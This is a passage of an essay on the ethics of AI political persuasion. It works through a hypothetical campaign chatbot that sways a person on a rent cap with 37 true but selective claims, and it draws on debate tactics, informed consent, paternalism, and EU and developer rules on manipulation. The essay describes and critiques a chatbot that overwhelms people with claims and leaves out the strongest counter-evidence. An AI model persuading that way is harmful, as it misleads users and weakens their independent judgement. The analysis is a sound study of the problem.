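In spoken debate, overwhelming an opponent with claims is called the Gish gallop. Eugenie Scott, founding director of the National Center for Science Education, a US organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, coined the term in 1994. She named it after Duane Gish, a creationist who often debated biologists. According to Scientific American (2024), Gish talked fast and confidently and bombarded opponents with falsehoods and irrelevant points.

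The tactic works because making a claim is quicker than answering it. If each claim takes ten seconds to state and a minute to rebut, three minutes of galloping requires 18 minutes of rebuttal. The opponent has to leave most of the claims unanswered, and the audience may conclude that the opponent has no answer to them.

Scott's definition of a Gish gallop does not require the claims to be false. NCSE quotes her describing "a ton of information, accurate or not" that an opponent can't refute in the time available. But a Gish gallop is much less objectionable if the claims are true and fairly chosen, because the audience is then right to think that the opponent can't refute them.

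What remains is closer to a tactic called squid ink. *Gish gallop*, an article on the website Wordorigins, describes it as a similar torrent of accurate and relevant information. Many true facts can hide an important one. For example, a company asked for one safety report might hand over 50,000 genuine documents that include it. The company has disclosed everything, yet the people who asked are hardly better off than if it had refused.

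The rent conversation differs from both tactics. Brysbaert notes that readers, unlike listeners, can control the pace and go back over the words, so the recipient of a chat message has much more control than a debate audience. But a debate audience has an opponent who has studied the subject and can pick out the weakest claims, which the recipient has to do alone.

### What doctors have learned about disclosure

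Medicine has a similar problem with informed consent, the rule that patients must understand and agree to a treatment before they get it. A fuller list of side effects can leave a patient understanding less. If a doctor reads out 40 of them in alphabetical order, the patient may not notice that the 31st can be fatal, even though the doctor hasn't hidden anything.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital or court from consent in which a patient autonomously authorises a treatment. Autonomous authorisation requires substantial understanding, and a signature on a long form is poor evidence of that. In *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that fully specific consent is an illusion. She thinks patients should control how much information they receive and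 be able to withdraw their consent.

Shorter disclosure doesn't necessarily improve understanding. Christine Grady and colleagues (2017) compared a concise consent form with a standard one in a large HIV trial and found that participants understood the study about equally well with either. This resembles the conspiracy experiments, in which a concise chatbot persuaded people about as well as a wordier one. The extra text seems to have helped little in either case, though there is no sign that it did much harm.

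The comparison with medicine has limits. A patient authorises something that may be impossible to undo, while the person in the rent conversation only forms an opinion and can change it the next day. Doctors also have a duty to act in their patients' interests, and a campaign group has no such duty to the people it tries to persuade. So it would be too demanding to require a campaign to make sure everyone it talks to understands the evidence.

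O'Neill's suggestion about control is much less demanding, and it is easier to follow with a chatbot than with a printed form. The chatbot could give the three most important reasons for the cap and ask whether the recipient wants more. Someone who asks for all 37 would have little reason to object to receiving them.

### The argument from overload

The case against the rent conversation can now be stated without assuming that any claim is false, irrelevant or unfairly chosen:

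1. Giving a person reasons respects their rational agency only if it leaves them able to weigh those reasons.
2. Beyond some volume, people can't weigh the reasons they receive, and rely on the number of reasons instead.
3. The rent conversation exceeds that volume, and the campaign group chose the volume because it moves people.

Therefore, the rent conversation fails to respect the recipient's rational agency.

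Books are a problem for premise 1. An 80,000-word book about housing policy takes 5.6 hours to read at the average speed and contains far more facts than anyone could weigh. Nobody thinks its author has wronged the reader, partly because readers can spread a book over weeks and use the index to find what matters to them. But even a reader with unlimited time wouldn't weigh every fact, and doesn't need to. Mitchell and Douglas's definition of rational persuasion requires a person to recognise only some of the reasons.

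Premise 1 is therefore too demanding if it means that a person must be able to weigh all the reasons. A more defensible version is that persuaders shouldn't make their reasons much harder to weigh than necessary when they could easily avoid it. This version allows long books and long conversations. It counts against a chatbot that buries three important claims among 34 minor ones, but not against one that puts the important claims first and explains how the others relate to them. The objection therefore depends on how well the chatbot organises the claims and whether the recipient can choose how many to hear, not on the number of claims alone.

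### Stopping, rereading and asking

The most natural reply to premise 2 is that recipients can protect themselves. In the experiments, they could reread earlier replies, ask the chatbot to explain something, or end the conversation after the second turn. On this view, a person who has these options and doesn't use them was able to weigh the reasons and chose not to.

People do use these options in everyday life. Wang and colleagues studied more than 84,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about money and health, and counted how often users repeated a request or asked for clarification after a misunderstanding. Users didn't consistently do either more often when responses were longer, but length mattered in combination with other features. For example, a more varied vocabulary went with less repeated prompting in short responses, but this advantage shrank as responses got longer.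 Users also showed more signs of difficulty when they were trying to learn something than when they were looking up a simple fact.

This is good evidence that not every long reply overloads people, but weaker evidence that people cope well, because people ask for clarification only when they notice a problem. The accounting experiments suggest that they often don't notice. Someone who has lost track of what matters among 37 claims, but feels well informed, has no reason to ask.

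Each of the protections also has a cost in the rent conversation:

- Rereading all six replies would take another 7.4 minutes, so reading them twice would take longer than the whole conversation did.
- Asking about one claim brings another reply. At the average rate, that reply contains about six new claims.
- Checking a claim elsewhere takes time, and in the experiments the software blocked copying and pasting, so recipients would have had to retype it into a search engine.
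- Stopping early avoids the later claims but doesn't help with weighing the earlier ones.

A determined person could overcome all of these difficulties, so the reply succeeds against the claim that recipients can't weigh the reasons. It is weaker against the improved version of premise 1, because a persuader can make weighing needlessly difficult without making it impossible.

### What the AI experiments don't measure

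The AI persuasion experiments didn't measure overload directly. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may not inform people if a rapid stream of claims leaves them "drowning in information", but they don't claim to have observed this.

Their results don't settle the matter. Recipients said they learned more from the AI at full speed than from the constrained version and enjoyed the conversation more. This suggests that few people were overloaded, if overload means feeling stressed and confused. But if it means having more to weigh than time allows, the ratings are very weak evidence, since people can enjoy a conversation and feel informed without having weighed much of what they read.

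The link between the number of claims and persuasion doesn't reveal a threshold either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated this link in the 2025 experiments from averages for each prompt, which can't show how many claims it takes for a particular person to stop weighing them and start counting them. Overload is also just one of several possible reasons for the diminishing returns in the later experiments.

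An experiment could test directly for overload by varying the number of claims and the time to think, and by mixing in some plainly irrelevant claims. Afterwards, the researchers would show recipients the full list and ask which claims they would drop. If people who had received more claims were much worse at spotting the irrelevant ones but just as confident in their conclusion, that would strongly support premise 2. Until someone runs such a test, premise 2 is plausible but unproven for conversations as dense as the rent conversation.

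### Why the group chose so many

Premise 3 concerns the campaign group's motive. A group that follows the research has a clear reason to prefer fact-dense replies, because in the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the fact-heavy AI, compared with 24% to 34% for different kinds of human persuader.

Wanting to persuade people isn't disrespectful, and a group may sincerely believe that more facts will help them decide. One way to test this is to ask what the group would do if it learned that 12 well-organised claims gave people a better understanding than 37 but persuaded them 4 points less. A group that would switch to the 12 has made an honest mistake, while one that would keep the 37 is putting persuasion ahead of the recipient's ability to judge.

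The recipient's position is the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks respect depends on what happens to the recipient can drop the part of premise 3 about motive. But the complaint is then less serious, because people often overload each other without meaning to, and we usually consider that poor communication rather than a wrong.

### When the number of claims is good evidence

Recipients who fall back on the number of claims are not necessarily irrational. One defence is that people often have to trust someone who knows more. A patient who doesn't follow a doctor's explanation but sees that the doctor knows the research has good reason to accept the advice. Similarly, a recipient might reason that a chatbot that offers 37 relevant facts is well informed and so probably right about the cap.

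The doctor's knowledge is a good reason for trust because the doctor would recommend something else if the research supported it. The campaign's chatbot is just as knowledgeable, but it would argue for the cap whatever the research showed. Its 37 facts show the recipient that it knows the subject, but not whether the cap is a good idea.

Bayes' rule shows when the number of facts provides that evidence. Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 50% chance that the cap is a good policy. Suppose also that a persuader could find 37 supporting facts with probability 0.8 if the policy is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The probability that the policy is good, once the persuader has found them, is

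(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

So the number of facts alone should raise the recipient's confidence from 50% to 80%, before they have considered the content of any of them. But this depends on how hard the facts would have been to find if the policy were bad. The probabilities in the table are invented, but their order seems realistic.

| Who found the 37 facts | Probability of finding them if the policy is good | Probability if it is bad | Recipient's confidence afterwards |
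|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer with a few free evenings | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| A lobbying firm with research staff | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% |
| A language model | 0.99 | 0.97 | 51% |

If a model can always produce 37 facts for either side, the probability of seeing 37 facts for a claim is 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the number of facts should not change the recipient's belief. The individual facts could still be excellent reasons, but the recipient would have to weigh them to find out.

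Judging a case by the number of arguments for it was probably a decent rule when people had to collect the arguments themselves. Finding 37 relevant facts about rent caps took days, and it was harder for the side with less evidence. The students in the 1984 experiments who agreed more after reading nine arguments than after reading three may have been using a rule that had served them well. A language model removes most of the effort that made this rule work, but its replies look much like the product of that effort. People who have not adjusted will be too confident, which explains what could go wrong in the rent conversation better than the idea that they have stopped reasoning.

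A short list can be more informative than a long one. Under the probabilities in the table, the language model finds fewer than 37 facts 1% of the time if the policy is good and 3% of the time if it is bad. A short list should therefore lower the recipient's confidence that the policy is good from 50% to 25%, while a full list should raise it by less than one percentage point. But recipients will rarely learn that the model found too few facts, because a chatbot can pad its replies with weak claims.

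This is more complicated if the 37 claims fairly represent the evidence, because their number then reflects the strength of the case, and a recipient who relies on it reaches the right conclusion. But nothing in the conversation shows that the list is fair, and 37 claims from the landlords' association would have impressed the recipient just as much, so the recipient is right about the cap partly by luck.

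When the facts are true and fairly chosen, overload mainly reduces the recipient's understanding. They hold a correct view but can't explain it well or tell which new evidence should change it. That is a real loss, but on its own it gives them only a mild complaint against the campaign group. Overload is more dangerous when the facts are false or one-sided, because a person who judges an argument by its number of claims is unlikely to notice.

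Recipients can still easily test whether the number of facts is evidence for the cap by asking the same chatbot, or a different one, for as many relevant facts against the cap as it can find. If it quickly produces another 37, the length of the first list was no evidence for the cap. If it runs out after five, the length was probably some evidence. This check works only if the chatbot searches thoroughly and doesn't pad the list, but it doesn't require the recipient to weigh all 74 claims.

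## Other wrongs and benefits of persuading with true reasons

Whether the campaign group manipulated the recipient and whether it wronged them are separate questions. Klenk thinks that parents often manipulate young children without doing anything wrong. Conversely, someone who approaches a widow at her husband's funeral with excellent reasons to sell the house treats her badly without manipulating her. So a reader who thinks the rent conversation consisted only of good reasons still has to ask whether something else was wrong with it, and whether the good it did makes up for that.

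### Wronging someone with good reasons

*Wrongful rational persuasion online*, by Mitchell and Douglas, is the most systematic treatment. They treat their four conditions as sufficient for rational persuasion, though other kinds of influence may also count. They deliberately keep the account narrow, excluding bribes, subliminal images and even reasons that the persuader only hints at, so that critics can't easily dismiss their examples as disguised manipulation.

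They then list five features that plausibly make an influence wrong:

- **Interference with autonomy:** it makes it harder for people to decide for themselves.
- **Induced mistake:** it leads them to believe something false or to give a reason the wrong weight.
- **Disrespect:** it treats them as less than a moral or rational equal.
- **Harm:** it leaves them worse off.
- **Lack of standing:** it isn't the persuader's place to persuade this person, about this matter, in this way.

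Each feature counts against an influence, but other considerations can outweigh it. Mitchell and Douglas assume that all five are real wrongs and look for cases of rational persuasion that involve them.

Mitchell and Douglas discuss a case from the philosopher Claudia Mills in which a politician tailors true messages to each audience. In a blue-collar neighbourhood, he talks about creating jobs and leaves out his support for gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian lobbying group about that support but leaves out his planned cuts to AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because nobody can cover every policy at every event. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he chooses topics by what will win votes, not by what each audience cares about most. Both audiences hear genuine reasons and act on them, but they may wrongly conclude that he has nothing important to say about the topics he left out.

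A chatbot could tailor its message much more finely, talking to tenants about evictions and to homeowners about quieter streets, and no journalist would see both messages. But personal information added very little to persuasion in the 2025 experiments. Tailoring is therefore harder to excuse, because a campaign would lose almost no persuasive power by having its chatbot make the same case to everyone.

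In another case, Daphne knows a shop is closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this time, that it is a weekday, and that none of its regular customers has mentioned a closure. Everything she says is true and is evidence that the shop is open, but she has misled him and may waste his afternoon. The campaign group is in Daphne's position if it knows the evidence as a whole counts against the cap.

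The case about standing concerns Bertha, who has just found out she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, has strong views and good arguments, and offers them unasked. Alice may speak too early, because Bertha hasn't had time to think, or too late, if Bertha has already decided. She may also not know Bertha well enough. A close friend could say the same things without doing anything wrong.

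This objection has little force against the rent conversation, because a rent cap is a public matter and the people it affects are entitled to argue about it. It would have more force against a chatbot that urged the recipient to sue their landlord or leave their partner. It may also explain a common reaction to foreign interference. Persily (2026), in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, points out that generative AI helps foreign intelligence services whose staff don't speak the target country's language well. Persily is concerned with disinformation, but many voters would presumably object even if a foreign service sent them only true and balanced facts. The best explanation may be that it isn't the service's place to sway their election.

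### Blaming the environment

Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, agrees that rational persuasion can do harm but mainly blames the environments where it happens. Marin describes someone looking online for a healthier diet. One camp recommends fat and another carbohydrates, and the two disagree about which blood marker matters. Both can cite real studies. A person with no medical training can't tell whose reasons are stronger, so the outcome depends on something trivial, such as which camp they came across first. They would count as rationally persuaded, but the diet they chose could still ruin their health.

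Marin argues that social media encourage people to overrate their ability to settle specialist questions. Marin also applies the question of standing to the person being persuaded, asking whether they are in a position to decide by their own reasoning alone. For questions about diet, Marin recommends staying undecided and asking a doctor.

The point about order also applies to rent. If the landlords' association had reached the recipient first with its own 37 true claims, the recipient might well have taken the other side. Marin's advice is harder to follow here because voters have no equivalent of a family doctor to consult about housing policy. They can rely on economists they trust, but they still have to decide how to vote.

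A chatbot's operator also can't excuse itself by blaming the environment as easily as a social media advertiser can. The advertiser can fairly say that someone else designed the feed. But the campaign group and the developer together decide how long the chatbot's replies are, whether the recipient can open the sources, and whether the chatbot offers to explain the other side, so they are responsible if that environment makes good reasoning difficult.

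### Reasons that nobody asked for

Paternalism is overriding or steering someone for their own good because you assume you know better. Cholbi (2016) notes that John Stuart Mill ruled out compelling people to act in their own interest but allowed reasoning with them and persuading them. In 2014 the philosopher George Tsai argued that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic, contrary to a common assumption.

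Tsai's main example, which Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, quotes at length, is remarkably close to fact-dense argument. Claire has offers from law schools and from PhD programmes in philosophy, and has another month to choose. Her father, Peter, wants her to study law, doubts that she will consider everything she should, and isn't open to changing his own mind. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, forecasts for the labour market and testimonials about how each profession treats women. All of it could be accurate. According to Tsai, Peter still treats her paternalistically, because three things are true:

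1. He acts out of distrust in her ability to gather and weigh the evidence for her own good.
2. He conveys that distrust to her.
3. He intrudes on her deliberation, so that she can't engage with the reasons independently and make the decision fully her own.

The campaign group fits this description only partly. Peter is worried about Claire's future, whereas the group wants support for a policy and may not care whether the recipient benefits. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning it interferes with people's inquiries for the sake of their own understanding. A group that only wants votes isn't acting for that purpose either. But the intrusion doesn't depend on the motive, because a recipient who gets 37 claims before thinking about rent caps at all has lost the chance to work out first what they care about.

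Galley thinks Tsai's conditions are too easy to meet. Anyone who offers a reason suspects that the other person may have missed something, so some distrust is unavoidable and harmless. Galley objects to how much evidence Peter brings, how early he brings it, how certain he sounds, and his refusal to listen to Claire's reasons. If Peter had mentioned one article Claire might have missed and been willing to hear why it didn't persuade her, few people would complain.

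A campaign's chatbot does badly on the last of these points. Even a good objection from the recipient can't change which side the chatbot argues for, and probably nobody at the campaign will read it. A canvasser can at least tell the campaign that people keep asking about repairs. Readers can't change a book's position either, but a chatbot that replies "that's a great point" can give the impression that an objection might change its own. A campaign could reduce the problem by having the chatbot admit that its position is fixed, or by reading the most common objections.

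### Asking for the case, and being approached with it

Tsai holds that objectionable persuasion is wrong partly because of what it does to a person's independence. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* offers a simpler explanation, that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. If so, it matters a great deal who started the conversation and what they wanted from it.

If someone asks a chatbot for the best case for a rent cap and it replies with 37 true claims, it probably doesn't wrong them. They chose the topic and the moment, and they asked for only one side. Answering doesn't express distrust of them, and it doesn't pre-empt their deliberation, because asking was part of it.

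Someone who instead asks whether a rent cap is a good idea, and gets the same 37 claims, has a real complaint. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* separates informing from persuading largely by whether the communicator is trying to move people in a particular direction. This user asked for information and got persuasion. They are arguably worse off than a person whom the campaign's chatbot contacts unprompted, since most people assume that the sender of an unsolicited political message wants something from them. This may also be the most important case in practice. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that a substantial share of political chatbot use is practical work with documents and institutions, where people want help and have no particular reason to expect advocacy.

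Marshall gives consent an even larger role. Marshall thinks people hold many political beliefs for personal reasons, such as loyalty to family and friends, and also take pride in those beliefs as signs of good judgement. This leaves a persuader with three bad options. Ignoring the personal reasons is insensitive, bringing them up is insulting, and working on them quietly is manipulative. If the recipient opposes the cap mainly because their parents are landlords, a chatbot that recites eviction figures ignores that reason. Fully informed, rational consent can remove this disrespect, whereas good consequences can only outweigh it, so a persuader who relies on good consequences may still owe the recipient an apology.

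Marshall's argument applies best to beliefs that are central to who someone is. Many opinions on ordinary policy questions probably aren't that central, since a 14-minute chat can shift them.

How much people need to know before they can consent is partly an empirical question. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning, shown to randomly chosen participants before a language model tried to change their views. In one study, another group also learned that model's specific motives. As the title indicates, the intervention gave people some protection. A similar notice had no detectable effect in the conspiracy experiments, so the topic or the wording may matter. But if a warning does reduce a chatbot's effect, a campaign that omits it for that reason is relying on persuading people who would have resisted if warned.

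Agreeing to talk is also different from agreeing with the conclusion. Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, drew on about 200 recorded hospital conversations in Norway, including ten with patients who were reluctant to accept the doctor's suggestion. Fleisje distinguishes convincing patients, who then want the treatment, from persuading them, which means getting them to consent while they still don't want it. One man dreaded having a needle in his spine and asked for a general anaesthetic. The doctor was attentive to his fears but kept giving sensible reasons for the spinal block until the man hesitantly gave in. Fleisje considers this paternalistic because the doctor dismissed the man's preference instead of changing it.

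A chatbot can keep arguing for as long as the other person keeps replying, and the risk of wearing people down is a bigger concern when it asks them to do something. A person who signs a petition after the sixth long reply may have come to believe in the cause, or may just want the conversation to be over.

### When no human can keep up

If a human opponent of the cap joined the rent conversation and typed at an elite debater's pace for the full 14 minutes, they would write about 480 words, or 13 for each of the chatbot's 37 claims. Reading the chatbot's replies would take about half of that time, leaving six words per claim.

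This need not wrong the recipient, who might be better served by one honest and knowledgeable persuader than by two slow ones. The landlords have the clearest complaint. A vote on a rent cap binds everyone, and the other side's speed at producing arguments is a poor reason for them to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that the side with the best AI could beat rivals who have a stronger case.

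Giving both sides the same AI would remove that complaint, and might make politics more equal than before. Hackenburg's team paid debaters £30 an hour and canvassers £140, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £7 in wages with a debater and £33 with a canvasser. Even at the lower rate, 10,000 conversations would cost £70,000, which most tenants' groups don't have. A chatbot should be able to hold them for much less. Persily likewise expects AI to help challengers with little money compete against well-funded incumbents, for example by replacing the teams who talk to voters online or by phone.

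But several inequalities would remain. If the landlords can pay to reach ten times as many people, they will change roughly ten times as many minds with the same model. Some people with a stake in the outcome have no campaign at all, such as those who would move to the city if it built more homes. And the companies that supply the models can decide which positions their models will produce arguments for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give suppliers power over the result even if every campaign had equal access.

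Equality between persuaders also doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs. Mitchell and Douglas cite an experiment in which researchers told people that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change and showed them a petition against the idea signed by 31,000 supposed scientists. The two messages cancelled each other out, although the petition was much weaker evidence. Two equally fluent chatbots could have the same effect on any question where the evidence strongly favours one side.

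A second persuader also wouldn't make the recipient any faster at checking claims. The recipient would probably gain more from an assistant of their own that has no stake in the cap and can check both sides' claims as fast as they arrive. Unlike matching the two campaigns, this would be fairer to the recipient, provided the assistant is accurate and neutral.

### The case for fact-dense AI persuasion

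Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI persuasion should be judged against what it replaces, and that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. Without the chatbot, the recipient in the rent conversation might have seen a leaflet with a slogan and one misleading statistic, or heard nothing about the cap at all. By that standard, 37 accurate claims from a source that answers questions could be a large improvement, even if they fall short of an ideal conversation with balanced evidence and unlimited time, which the recipient was never going to have. If the recipient had false beliefs about evictions or rents, accurate facts could correct them, much as the conspiracy experiments reduced belief in theories that were mostly false.

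Evidence works, which is also good news. If chatbots persuaded best with flattery or fear, every campaign would have a reason to flatter and frighten people. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the finding but considers the possibility that campaigns will race to find, distort or invent facts and eventually try to control the institutions that produce them. Stafford says something like this already happens, but doubts that facts will lose all their value as a result.

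*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 experiments, describes an ideal in which voters and policymakers consider the evidence for a range of views and the better argument wins. This requires reliable information about many positions. Very few people have ever had a patient, well-informed person explain housing policy to them and answer all their questions. Chatbots can offer this to almost anyone. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* suggests that chatbots already handle requests that would otherwise have gone to search engines, government websites or other people, or gone unanswered.

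Holding facts back can be insulting too. Galley imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets a pregnant waitress called Rebecca. She plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David has the evidence with him but says nothing, because he thinks she is incapable of reasoning about it. Galley considers this paternalistic and thinks David should assume that she has made a mistake she could correct. Similarly, a rule that chatbots may give voters only a few simple facts, because voters can't cope with more, could show them less respect than the 37 claims do. (A limit based on how much anyone can check in 14 minutes would be different, since it doesn't single out particular people as stupid.)

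This argument needs more direct evidence that people learn from political chatbots. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps people compare parties before an election. Users gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 when asked whether they had gained more understanding of the political landscape. The odds of reporting a higher gain were about 2.4 times as high for people who used chatbots every day as for people who rarely or never did. The daily users may have been better at getting useful answers, or they may just have liked chatbots. In the persuasion experiments, people felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, so self-reported gains can't show that anyone was better informed.

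### Correct beliefs without better judgement

Even a chatbot that leaves people with true beliefs may not help them judge the next claim they meet. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this over four weeks with 67 people in the US and UK. Each person took part in three sessions, two weeks apart:

1. They judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-generated.
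2. They discussed each item for up to nine rounds with a chatbot that could search the web and argued for the correct answer.
3. They judged the same items again.
4. They judged new items without any help.

With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy was on average 21.3 percentage points higher than before the conversation. When their first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. This was close to a best case for AI assistance, because the researchers had removed the items that their system got wrong.

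People did not get better at telling real items from fake ones without help. In the last session, their accuracy on new items after talking to the chatbot was 15.3 points lower than at the same stage of the first session, almost entirely because they mistook more fake items for real ones. Their accuracy at the start of the session, before any help, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

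These results are good evidence that the conversations didn't teach much, since an improvement of more than about two points is unlikely. They are weaker evidence that the chatbot made people worse, because Rani and colleagues describe no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI. Boredom or harder items in the last session could explain the drop, and the researchers suggest that fatigue, or short-term dependence on the AI, was partly responsible. Also, of the 105 people they recruited, 28 dropped out and ten failed attention checks.

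It isn't wrong to tell people something without teaching them how to check it, as encyclopedias do. But people in the persuasion experiments mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and learning accurate facts about evictions from one chatbot leaves a person no better prepared for another that deceives them. The benefit of accurate AI persuasion therefore lasts only as long as the chatbots people talk to stay accurate.

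A chatbot that tried to build people's judgement would probably argue differently. Rani and colleagues used an AI model to classify what the chatbot did in each conversation. Guiding questions correlated with higher accuracy on fake items before people got any help (0.46), while giving away the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy (−0.31). These results are exploratory, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. If the questions did help, a chatbot could ask the recipient what a rent cap would have to achieve to be worth having, and what evidence would show that it had. But a campaign that pays for changed minds has little reason to want a chatbot to spend time on questions when it could make another dozen claims instead.

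## How laws, AI developers and evaluators draw the line

If a campaign gains nothing from having its chatbot ask questions, it will change the chatbot only in response to a law, a supplier's policy or a failed test. Most current rules and tests are designed to catch trickery or serious harm. The rent conversation shows little sign of either, so it would pass most of them.

### Definitions that researchers use

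*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rationally persuasive AI output from manipulative output. Both are likely to convince people to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour. Rationally persuasive output provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

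These definitions concern the output and its likely effect, so they apply whether or not the model, the developer or the campaign group intended anything. But the same output can be both rationally persuasive and manipulative. The rent conversation is rationally persuasive because its 37 claims are relevant facts. It is also manipulative if the recipient agreed mainly through the heuristic that a long list usually means a strong case, and this left their judgement worse.

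El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the two kinds of influence mix, and call the distinction "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about their body. The coach could drop the shaming and keep the facts, but in the rent conversation the same 37 claims would be both the evidence and the cue.

The definitions also leave unclear whether omitting facts counts as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that rational persuasion can do harm when people lack important information. For example, someone might persuade a carer to give a child a nutritious meal when the carer has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. But a persuader who knew about the allergy and talked only about vitamins would surely be misrepresenting the meal. The rent chatbot is closer to this second persuader, because it could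 have supplied the landlord figures just as easily.

Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, but they suggest a more psychological way to distinguish them. They say that people who have been rationally persuaded understand how and why their beliefs changed and endorse the new ones, while manipulated people feel "played". Jones and Bergen add that how far this distinction holds up may be an empirical question. For the rent conversation, researchers could show recipients the prompt and the landlord figures afterwards and ask whether they still held their new view.

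### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some manipulative uses of AI. A 2023 draft of the ban, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, had four elements, and a system had to meet all of them:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
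3. It does this by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

The rent conversation isn't subliminal, because the recipient reads every claim. The draft wording doesn't define manipulation, so it is unclear whether the conversation is purposefully manipulative. A prosecutor could argue that the group's chatbot withheld the landlord figures on purpose, but the group may never have known the figures existed.

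The second element concerns behaviour, whereas the recipient only changed an opinion. The group presumably wants a vote or a signature eventually, so it does aim to change behaviour. But distorting behaviour must mean more than changing it, or every successful campaign would meet this element.

Critics' strongest argument concerns the third element, because the recipient's decision can be less well informed than if the chatbot had mentioned the landlords, even if it is better informed than before the conversation. But it is hard to show that any particular person would have decided differently, since the experiments measure average shifts across many people.

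The fourth element almost certainly puts the rent conversation outside the ban. Supporting a rent cap does not significantly harm a person. If the city adopted the cap and builders left, other people might suffer, but only after many voters and officials made their own decisions. A court would also have to decide whether the cap was a bad policy, which the two campaigns dispute. If a chatbot used equally true and selective facts to talk someone with diabetes out of taking insulin, the harm would be obvious. The ban would treat the two conversations differently because of their results, even though the method was the same.

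The draft is not the law in force. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports that the adopted Article 5 also applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely. The Google DeepMind paper uses a lower threshold in its own tests, because causing significant harm in an experiment would be unethical and because small harms to individuals might add up to a large harm to society. The second reason applies well to political persuasion, where a hundred thousand conversations might matter even if no single one matters much.

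### What AI developers promise

Companies have also set their own rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such efforts remain voluntary.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches it if it can manipulate people well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory because research on the subject is young.

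The threshold applies to a model rather than a single conversation, and swaying opinion on one city's rent cap falls far short of severe harm, though swaying a national election might qualify. Even then, the level covers "manipulative capabilities", so a model that changed millions of minds with true facts might not count. For chemical and biological weapons, Google also tracks a lower level at which harm could be significant but not severe, but it has no such level for manipulation. When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it may also consider whether other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. That is reasonable for one company's decision, but if every company reasons this way, persuasive models could spread while each company judges that it has added little risk.

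Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) calls persuasion beneficial when it relies on facts and evidence and serves the person's own interest. It defines harmful manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in how people feel and think to trick them into choices that hurt them. Neither description fits the case of a small landlord who comes to support the cap after reading 37 true claims from the chatbot. The chatbot used facts, but not to serve the landlord's interest, and it may not have tricked anyone.

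OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganises it around five values, two of which bear on the rent conversation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts, and supporting human agency means leaving people better able to understand their options and decide for themselves.

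A model that knows about the landlords and doesn't mention them has still said nothing untruthful about what it knows. The omission does less well on human agency, because someone who has never heard the main objection to a policy is in a weaker position to choose. But the first of the five values is faithfulness to human intent, and the campaign group intends to win support for the cap. Under the Spec, developers (the businesses and groups that build products on OpenAI's models) direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries. The campaign group would be the developer here, and the recipient would be only a user. This would be a difficult case, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new version's added examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Mowshowitz otherwise finds the new version similar to the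 old one in philosophy and practice.

The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is firmer and prohibits using the company's models, in any deployment, for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Ten thousand conversations about rent would certainly be scaled, so they would be prohibited if they count as manipulation. The document also gives developers broad latitude, and OpenAI acknowledges in it that users may not see a developer's instructions or share the developer's goals.

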